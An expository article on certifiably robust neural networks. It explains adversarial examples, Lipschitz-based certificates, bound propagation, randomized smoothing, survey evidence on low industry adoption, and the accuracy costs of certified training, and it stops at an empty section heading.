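# Why certifiably robust models are rarely adopted, and what that predicts for safety guarantees

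## What a robustness certificate is and how it is made

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that studies neural networks whose answers come with a proof of stability. A network that classifies images turns a list of pixel values into one score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Its answer is the class with the highest score. For most networks, nobody can say how far an image must change before the answer changes too. If a network is certifiably robust, a program can take a particular image and compute a distance within which no change will alter the answer. The field is about ten years old, and companies still rarely deploy a model because it offers such proofs. The reasons matter beyond image recognition, because some researchers hope to prove safety properties of far larger AI systems.

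### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The field grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were very hard to see. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich. Such harmful changes are rare, so an attacker has to search for them, and random noise does much less damage. When the researchers added noise so heavy that handwritten digits became hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly, but it misclassified all the adversarial versions, which had been changed far less.

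A proof of robustness needs a threat model, the set of things an attacker is assumed to be able to do. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the usual one. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may change the input in any way as long as the total change stays below a fixed size. Researchers measure that size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. Suppose an attacker changes two pixel values by 0.03 and 0.04. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, 0.07. The ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.04.

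The radius is the largest size of change that the threat model allows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Radii in different norms are hard to compare. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is numerically smaller than a Euclidean radius of 1, but it lets the attacker change every pixel value by 8 levels at once, which adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 12 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

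### Certificates and three kinds of accuracy

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no change to that input below a stated size alters the model's answer. The certified radius is that size, measured in a stated norm.

A certificate establishes that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate shows only that it would make the same mistake on every nearby picture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, also distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. A network may resist every attack even though nobody can prove it. Conversely, a simple linear classifier is easy to certify because a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest point where the answer flips, but that distance may be tiny.

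Researchers report several figures for the same model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under the best known attacks, without proof that other attacks would fail. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also has a certificate at a given radius.

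In a hypothetical test of 100 pictures, a network classifies 90 correctly. Attacks within a given radius make it misclassify 20 of those, and a proof program certifies 55 at the same radius. Clean accuracy is therefore 90%, empirical robust accuracy 70% and certified accuracy 55%. The true share of pictures that no attack within that radius could make the network misclassify lies between 55% and 70%. As Li and colleagues put it, attacks and proofs approach this share from two sides, because stronger attacks lower the upper bound and better proofs raise the lower one.

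The gap between the two figures can hide real failures. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a seemingly robust network still classified correctly under a strong attack with 200 search steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed changes found a version that the network classified as a two.

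### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

The certificates that take the least computation use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L, a change of size d in the picture changes the whole list of scores by at most L × d.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned this into a certified radius for the Euclidean norm. Suppose the change lowers the top score by a and raises the runner-up by b. The movement of the score list is itself a Euclidean length, so a² + b² cannot exceed (L × d)². Within that limit the sum a + b is greatest when a and b are equal, and its greatest value is √2 × L × d. The gap between the two scores, which researchers call the margin, can therefore shrink by no more than √2 × L × d. The answer cannot change while the margin exceeds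 that amount, so:

certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (L × √2)

Every other class scores lower than the runner-up and can't close its gap to the top class any faster, so only the runner-up needs checking. For norms other than the Euclidean norm, a different constant replaces the √2, but the rest of the argument is the same.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a picture a top score of 0.62 and a runner-up score of 0.30. The margin is 0.32, and dividing it by 1.414 gives a certified radius of about 0.23. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 58 levels out of 255, or 1,000 values by a little under 2 levels each, without changing the answer. The calculation needs only L and the scores from one ordinary run of the network.

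L is hard to determine. A network is a chain of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. If two successive layers can each magnify a change by at most 1.5, together they can magnify it by at most 2.25, so multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Twenty layers with a norm of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300. With that bound, the margin of 0.32 certifies a radius of about 0.00007. The smallest change that an ordinary digital image can record, one brightness level in one pixel, has size 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certificate is valid but covers no altered picture that could be stored as an ordinary image file.

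A large margin does not make such a network robust. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard image classifier around one photograph. The margin was 10.2 at the photograph itself and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built for certification had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

Multiplying the layer constants also overstates the network's sensitivity, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that on a small, conventionally trained image classifier the product was about 40 times larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack needed a change of 0.97. Most of that gap came from the weakness of the proof rather than the network.

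### Building networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The usual remedy is to design the network so that the product stays at 1. A 1-Lipschitz network's scores never change by more than its input does, and a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is always 1-Lipschitz. Most designers go further and use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Matrices that shrink some directions would also satisfy the bound, but twenty such layers could shrink the differences between classes along with the attacker's changes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that the product of the layer constants can be a tight bound when the weights are orthogonal.

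Ordinary training adjusts weights freely and would soon destroy orthogonality. Brau and colleagues sort the countermeasures by where the designer imposes the constraint.

- **A penalty.** The designer adds a term to the training objective that grows as a weight matrix departs from orthogonality. This is simple, but the penalty competes with the classification task, and the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. The penalty alone therefore does not guarantee a constant of 1.
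- **A parameterization.** Training adjusts a set of free numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions the free number could be an angle and the formula the matrix that rotates the plane by that angle. Whatever angle training arrives at, a rotation preserves lengths. Larger matrices need costlier formulas, and the program must evaluate them throughout training.
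- **The optimizer.** The weights start out orthogonal, and the training algorithm removes from each update the part that would break orthogonality, then moves the matrix along the curved set of orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues use this approach. Their shortcuts let small numerical errors build up, so they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

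The network also has simple nonlinear functions between its matrix layers, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases differences among negative inputs, so designers often prefer functions that lose less information, such as sorting the numbers within small groups or taking absolute values.

A 1-Lipschitz network trained in the ordinary way may still produce margins close to zero, which make its certificates correct but too small to be useful. To widen the margins, Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a target radius c and add √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong class before measuring the error during training. In the example above, a target radius of 0.25 would raise the runner-up's score from 0.30 to about 0.65. That is higher than the correct class's 0.62, so the picture would count as a mistake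 and training would continue to widen the margin. On their small classifier, this method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

The target c cannot be raised without limit. A function that gives the same answer to every picture is perfectly robust, and Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that this constant function becomes the best solution when c is very large. Training for certificates moves the network somewhat closer to a constant function, which is why it starts to lose clean accuracy.

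### Bound propagation and complete verification

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole network describes its worst-case sensitivity across all inputs, including meaningless ones. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to study local bounds, since the network may be much less sensitive near a particular input. Bound propagation is a local method that passes a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to bound the possible outputs.

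*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) illustrates the arithmetic with a neuron that doubles its first input, adds the second and applies a ReLU. If the first input can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the second anywhere between 2 and 3, the smallest possible sum is 2 × 0 + 2 = 2 and the largest is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output lies between 2 and 5, and this becomes an input range for the next layer. (When a weight is negative, the upper end of the input range gives the lower end of the output range.) At the last layer, the program certifies the input if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Gowal and colleagues report that these interval calculations take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

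The method loses precision because it discards the relations between quantities. Albarghouthi's example is a network that computes x + (−x), which is always zero. If x lies between 0 and 1, then −x lies between −1 and 0, and interval arithmetic puts the sum between −1 and 1. These errors can accumulate over many layers until the final ranges overlap, which leaves robustness unproven. More elaborate versions replace the intervals with shapes that record how quantities depend on one another. One of these, the zonotope, gives exactly zero in this example, but it takes more computation.

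Gowal and colleagues showed that training can also tighten the bounds. They trained networks on a mixture of the ordinary error and the error under worst-case scores, with the right class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound, slowly raising the radius from zero. Plain interval arithmetic gave fairly tight bounds on the resulting networks, although it often gives very loose ones on networks trained without it.

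Complete verification avoids approximation. A ReLU has two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once a program fixes the mode of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any allowed change alters the answer. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the search practical for small networks by delaying the split into cases and first ruling out as many cases as possible. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the same team, describes applying the method to an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.

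When a complete verifier cannot certify an input, an adversarial example exists, but when bound propagation fails, either the input is vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose to tell. Complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. Li and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless P equals NP, no fast approximation can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network.

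### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a certificate from how often each class is predicted. It does not analyse the inside of the network. Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier and define a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original would most often give if random Gaussian noise were added to the input. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original may remain as fragile as before.

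Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the winning class over the noisy copies and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius in the Euclidean norm is:

certified radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to 1.28 and a probability of 0.1 to −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

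The proof considers the worst possible original classifier with those probabilities. Shifting the picture by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. With two classes, the winning class's share falls most when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, with the winning class on the side the cloud is moving away from. Its share after the shift is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position back to a probability. The share reaches one half when d equals σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is again 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Any real classifier does at least as well as this worst case. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier than these probabilities.

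Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them. Cohen and colleagues' experiments used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit on its probability. The program abstained if the limit was not above one half. Sampling also caps the radius, because the program cannot conclude that the probability is exactly 1 even if all 100,000 copies agree. With noise of 0.5, the largest radius it can certify is about 1.9.

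Certificates from smoothing are therefore probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues set the procedure so that unlucky noise samples had at most a 0.1% chance of making it report too large a radius. If the reported radius is right, no change within it alters the smoothed classifier's answer, so the 0.1% is not the rate at which attacks succeed. Certificates from Lipschitz constants, bound propagation and complete verification are deterministic, since they involve no sampling and hold with certainty if the program computes its bounds correctly.

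Smoothing, like the Lipschitz approach, limits how sensitive the model is to changes in its input, but it does so by averaging over noise rather than by constraining the weights. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, the smoothed probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the original classifier was, and Brau and colleagues derive the smoothing radius from that fact. The averaging requires many runs of the classifier for each certificate.

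### The vocabulary of formal methods

Much of this work borrows from formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying what a program or circuit must do and proving that it does so. Albarghouthi traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always finishes and gives the right result. Turing proved a small statement about each instruction and then combined the statements. Bound propagation does much the same with the layers of a network.

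A specification is a precise statement of the property that a proof establishes. It commonly has a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. For robustness, the precondition is that the altered picture lies within a given distance of the original, and the postcondition is that the network assigns both the same class. One specification for the collision-avoidance networks covered a slow intruder more than 55,947 feet away and set a limit on one of the network's output scores. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition, so an adversarial example is a counterexample to robustness.

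Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so nobody can write a specification for recognizing cats. Robustness became the most studied property of neural networks partly because it avoids this problem by requiring only that similar inputs receive the same answer. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who consider specification harder than verification.

A proof is an argument that the specification holds for every input it covers, and a checker is a program that accepts or rejects such arguments. A checker is sound if it never approves a false claim and complete if it approves every true one. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so it fails to certify some true claims. Users can tolerate missing some certificates, but a certificate from an unsound checker gives them no guarantee.

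A certification method that is sound on paper can still be implemented incorrectly. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable errors in the published software for one well-known type of Lipschitz-based network. In one demonstration, the software certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within the certified radius. Brau and colleagues also warn about a common way of estimating a layer's spectral norm. The method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

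The word "certified" has another meaning in industry. Aviation authorities and medical regulators certify a product when their officials decide that it meets legal and technical standards, usually after reviewing tests, documents and the manufacturer's working practices. Their decision covers the whole product in its intended use, and they can revoke it. A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a theorem about one function near one input. Neither kind of certification implies the other, so a network with a certificate for every picture in its test set may still have no regulator's approval for any use.

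## Where certified models are used and who asks for them

A company can use a certification technique without using its certificates. An engineer may limit a network's Lipschitz constant because training then runs more smoothly, and never compute a certified radius. To judge how far certified models have spread, it helps to separate four levels of use:

- Research use: researchers publish code, train models on standard test sets and report certified accuracy.
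- Use for another purpose: engineers apply the same technique for a different benefit, such as stable training.
- Reliance: a deployed system contains the model, and someone makes decisions that depend on the proved bound.
- Requirement: a regulator or customer will not accept the system without the proof.

Strictly speaking, adoption begins at reliance. Most of the known examples fall short of it.

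### The evidence that adoption is low

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certified defences "are not widely adopted", while practitioners put vulnerable models into production anyway. They had little reason to understate certification's success, since their paper argues in favour of it and several of them build Lipschitz-based networks themselves. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who are more critical of the field, reach the same conclusion in *Position*. They write that certification projects have stayed at "low levels of technology readiness", meaning closer to the laboratory than to proven operation. Both groups know the field well, but neither gives a count of deployed models.

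The available numbers are indirect, because they come from studies of how companies protect machine learning against attacks of any kind. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations. Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked which attack would hurt most, ten organizations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against such manipulation.

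In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing platform, to find out why defences against attacks are rarely adopted. Almost none had attacked their own models before release or considered doing so, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. The interviewees lacked production-ready defences, and it was often unclear whether the machine learning team or the security team was responsible. Mink and colleagues note that certified defences can lower accuracy, add complexity and require larger models. Those drawbacks can't be the whole explanation, because most of these teams had not taken the easier step of testing a model against known attacks.

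Many practitioners also doubt that anyone will attack them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. 17% rated an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months as likely or very likely, and about half rated it as unlikely. Only three described a real case of evasion, which means altering an input so that a model gets it wrong. One involved job applicants gaming a hiring system. The other two involved image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Among practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant to their work, the most common reason was that an attacker could not reach the input data. Others said that their application ruled it out or that nobody would have a motive.

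*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a second survey by much of the same team, gives some idea of whether that confidence is justified. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. In 4.1% of cases outsiders could both submit inputs and inspect the model, which the strongest evasion attacks require. Attacks that don't require inspecting the model were possible in 34.6% of cases. The higher figure is a better measure of where certificates could help, because certificates usually assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, and a proof that holds against that attacker also holds against one who knows less. Both figures may be too low, because a quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the questions about access.

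There is little newer evidence. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks than those with a background in machine learning alone, but with only 12 participants, one or two different answers could change that finding. A larger survey, for the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered 350 businesses. Interviewers telephoned 50 in each of seven sectors, according to Stedman of the polling firm IFF Research. Nearly half of the respondents had no security practices specific to AI, according to the firm's summary, *DSIT* (2025).

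These studies can't show what share of companies use certificates, because their questions covered attacks and defences in general. Their participants volunteered, and a company with a strong defence may prefer to keep it secret. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that their sample contained no start-ups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields, where one would expect more protection. Most of the interviews also took place before 2024, and priorities may have changed since. The evidence supports the view that certified models are rare, but it doesn't establish that nobody relies on one.

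### A certified network at CERN

There is at least one well-documented case of reliance on certified models, and it does not involve attackers. The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, studies proton collisions. Its detector produces far more data than anyone could store, so a system called the trigger selects in real time which collisions to keep. The trigger reduces the volume of data by a factor of about 400, and physicists cannot recover the collisions it discards. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two small networks that now do part of this selection. They recognize the decay of particles containing a beauty quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before breaking up.

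The physicists worried that the detector's limited precision and drifting calibration could make the same kind of collision produce slightly different numbers on different days. They therefore set an upper limit on each network's Lipschitz constant to suit the detector's expected precision. If the constant were 1.5, for example, a calibration error that shifted the inputs by at most 0.02 could move the network's score by at most 0.03. When physicists publish a measurement, they have to estimate how much instabilities in the detector could have distorted it, and the proved limit makes that easier. They are relying on a guarantee in a working system, although it limits how far a score can move and does not give a certified radius for each collision.

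The networks also come with a proof that raising certain inputs, such as a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam, can never lower the score. In simulations, an ordinary network of the same size tended to reject particles that had travelled unusually far, because few of them were in its training data. The constrained network kept more of them and did about as well on the rest. This matters to physicists because undiscovered particles might leave the same kind of trace.

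LHCb got these guarantees without losing performance. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new networks perform better than the decision trees used in the previous run, while meeting stricter limits on speed and data volume. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), a paper on this type of network, says LHCb uses it because it is simple and practical, and gives the data rate as about 40 terabits per second. That is roughly the rate at which data enters the whole trigger. The networks that Delaney and colleagues describe work in the second stage, after the first has cut the volume by a factor of about 20.

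This case was unusually favourable for several reasons. One of the two networks takes nine numbers as input and has four hidden layers with 16, 32, 64 and 32 units, which comes to about 5,000 adjustable weights if the layers are fully connected. Each input is a physical quantity whose measurement error the experimenters can estimate, so they had a principled way to choose the bound. A company that classifies photographs has hundreds of thousands of pixel values per image and no comparable way to decide how large a change to guard against.

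### Near-deployments in other fields

Examples from aviation, railways, medical imaging and malware detection are still at the research stage. The best-known aviation example, the collision-avoidance system that Reluplex analysed, was experimental.

Railways have a more recent candidate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents Lipschitz-constrained networks that label every pixel of a picture, for instance as road or pedestrian. One of the team works at SNCF, the French national railway company. Each pixel has its own certified radius, and the program assumes that an attacker will overturn the least secure labels first. In the Euclidean norm, the squared radii of the overturned labels can add up to no more than the square of the attack's total change. For a total change of 0.25, that limit is 0.0625. Suppose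 the three weakest pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.06, and a fourth pixel would add at least 0.04, so no attack of that size can change more than three labels.

Massena and colleagues computed such certificates in under a tenth of a second for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, fast enough for some live systems. Their main test images show city streets, and SNCF's involvement is a sign of interest but not evidence that the method is used on trains. Brau and colleagues cite the same work as a step towards reliable analysis of medical images.

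Malware detection needs a different measure of change, because a program file is a sequence of bytes and an attacker can insert or delete some of them. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Huang and others that certifies sequence classifiers against a limited number of such edits. Huang's team tested it on malware detectors, but only in a research experiment.

### Lipschitz constraints for other purposes

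Lipschitz constraints, the technique behind many certificates, are used more widely than the certificates themselves. Brau and colleagues describe several uses that have nothing to do with robustness, and the best known is in image generators. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a critic that scores how real they look. The generator learns to produce images that score higher. Early versions were hard to train, partly because a critic that separated real from generated images too easily gave the generator little information about how to improve.

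The Wasserstein GAN, from 2017, requires its critic to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the critic's scores can't change faster than the images do. The critic is trained to maximize the gap between its average score for real images and its average score for generated ones. Without the constraint, it could double the gap by doubling all its scores. The constraint limits the gap, and its largest possible value equals a distance between the two collections of images, roughly the least total movement that would turn one into the other. This distance shrinks gradually as the generated images improve, so the generator gets useful feedback throughout training.

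Miyato and others later enforced the constraint with less computation by using spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. The estimate can be slightly too low, which could invalidate a certificate. In an image generator, a low estimate only makes the critic a little more sensitive than intended, which is harmless if training still works. Engineers who want stable training can therefore use quick approximations that would not suffice for a certificate.

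Researchers have also used the constraint in other ways. Lunz and others trained a 1-Lipschitz network to tell real images from crude reconstructions, then used its scores to guide better reconstructions from indirect measurements. Béthune and others used a related constraint to limit how much noise a private training method needs. Massi and others simulated analogue audio circuits by repeating a calculation until the answer settles. The answer is certain to settle if each repetition brings any two possible answers closer together, which a Lipschitz-bounded network can guarantee.

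In most of these cases, users can see the benefit in the ordinary output, such as more stable training or a better-looking reconstructed image. A robustness certificate changes nothing that users see in normal use, and its value depends on an attack or fault that may never happen.

### What customers, laws and standards ask for

Some customers want robustness but don't ask for proof of it. One organization told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. An engineer elsewhere came closer to asking for a bound: "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?"

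Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to be resilient against attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article also allows developers to achieve robustness through backup systems and fail-safe plans. It specifies no norm, radius or method of proof, so a developer could try to comply by using attack tests, input filters and monitoring. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for most of them, to December 2027 at the latest.

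ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, comes closest to describing a certificate. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks, but it is voluntary and helps organizations that have already decided to attempt a proof. Broader standards place more weight on process. Cullen and colleagues note that the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, both call for continuous monitoring and assessment of risk. They suggest that a small organization might satisfy an auditor just by keeping a record of its certificates, but neither framework requires certificates.

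In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024. In the guidance, the agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust, and it treats formal methods as one possible way to do so. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI.

Three recent American state laws apply to developers of the largest general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can do all of this without proving anything mathematically about a model.

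## The accuracy cost of certified training

Without a legal requirement for proofs, a company needs its own reasons to accept the drawbacks of certified models. The best-measured drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Researchers measure this loss mainly on two public collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is much harder to classify.

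### What certified models score

Hu and colleagues compared their own design, LipNeXt, with earlier Lipschitz-based networks. The table lists some of their CIFAR-10 results at three Euclidean radii. At the smallest radius, 36/255 or about 0.14, an attacker can change a single pixel value by up to 36 on its 0-to-255 scale.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
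|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with generated pictures (2026) | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

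Over five years, clean accuracy rose by about 10 points and certified accuracy at the smallest radius by about 12. For the last row, Hu and colleagues gained roughly another 8 points on both measures by doubling the size of the network and adding generated images to the training data. These still appear to be the highest published figures for deterministic certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for Euclidean radii.

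Progress on ImageNet has been slower. The largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. BRONet had already reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated training images, so the improvement is mostly in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for radius 1, with 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

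The best ordinary classifiers had passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet by 2021, far above any certified model. A company that switched from one of them to the best certified model would go from about one mistake in ten pictures to more than four in ten. The difference is much smaller on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach about 100% there. LipNeXt needed half a billion parameters and extra data to reach 92.7%, which is roughly what a small ordinary network achieves.

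A company worried about attacks could also choose a model that resists them but has no proof of robustness. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, in which a program attacks each training image and the network learns from the altered version. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach 74% empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Brau and colleagues still called the state of the art in October 2026. The attacker in that test could change every pixel value by up to 8 levels, for a total Euclidean distance of up to about 1.7. That is 12 times the radius of 36/255, so the 74% is not comparable with the certified figures in the table.

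In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison by attacking networks of similar size with the same program, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. An adversarially trained network classified 87.0% of clean pictures correctly and 61.9% under attack. Their most robust Lipschitz network, which allows a proof of robustness, scored 76.9% and 53.0%, about ten points lower in clean accuracy and nine in measured robustness. Larger networks and generated pictures would raise the Lipschitz scores, but they help adversarial training too. *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, a 2022 paper, reports that networks trained with approximate bounds were also less accurate, less robust and less fair than adversarially trained ones.

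### How designers trade accuracy for certificates

The size of the accuracy loss depends partly on the upper limit that the designer sets on the network's Lipschitz constant before training. Chiron and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 several times, each time with a different limit.

| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Correct under attack at radius 0.5 (%) |
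|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

Dividing all of a finished network's scores by 128 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 128, but changes neither its answers nor its certified radii. The limit on the constant still matters because of how training measures error. The usual measure converts scores into probabilities and keeps penalizing the network until it gives the correct class a probability close to 1.

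With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a margin of about 4.6 between the scores. The margin can grow by at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant per unit of distance from the class boundary. If that constant is limited to 1, a picture must lie at least 3.2 from the boundary, which is 23 times the radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Training therefore keeps pushing the boundary away from pictures that are already safe, which makes it harder to correct difficult pictures that the network still gets wrong. If the limit is 128, a distance of 0.025 is enough, so training does little more to increase the margin well before the picture is safe at a radius of 0.14.

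Certified accuracy peaks at a limit of 4, and tightening the limit to 1 lowers all three scores. A very strict limit also makes the network underconfident. At a limit of 1, its confidence was on average 23 points below its accuracy. Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts the limit during training until confidence and accuracy agree, which on CIFAR-10 happens at a limit of about 35. The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy but certified only 34.5% of the pictures, so a designer who wants trustworthy confidence scores may have to accept fewer certificates. The designer can recover many of them by also requiring a wider margin in the error measure, but clean accuracy then falls to 76.9%.

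Béthune and others argued in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz networks can draw the same class boundaries as ordinary ones, and that the designer chooses the balance between accuracy and robustness by adjusting the error measure. An experiment in Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports them. A single 1-Lipschitz architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on how they measured error during training. The accuracy loss comes from requiring wide margins, since the Lipschitz limit alone lowers accuracy very little.

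### Whether the classes overlap

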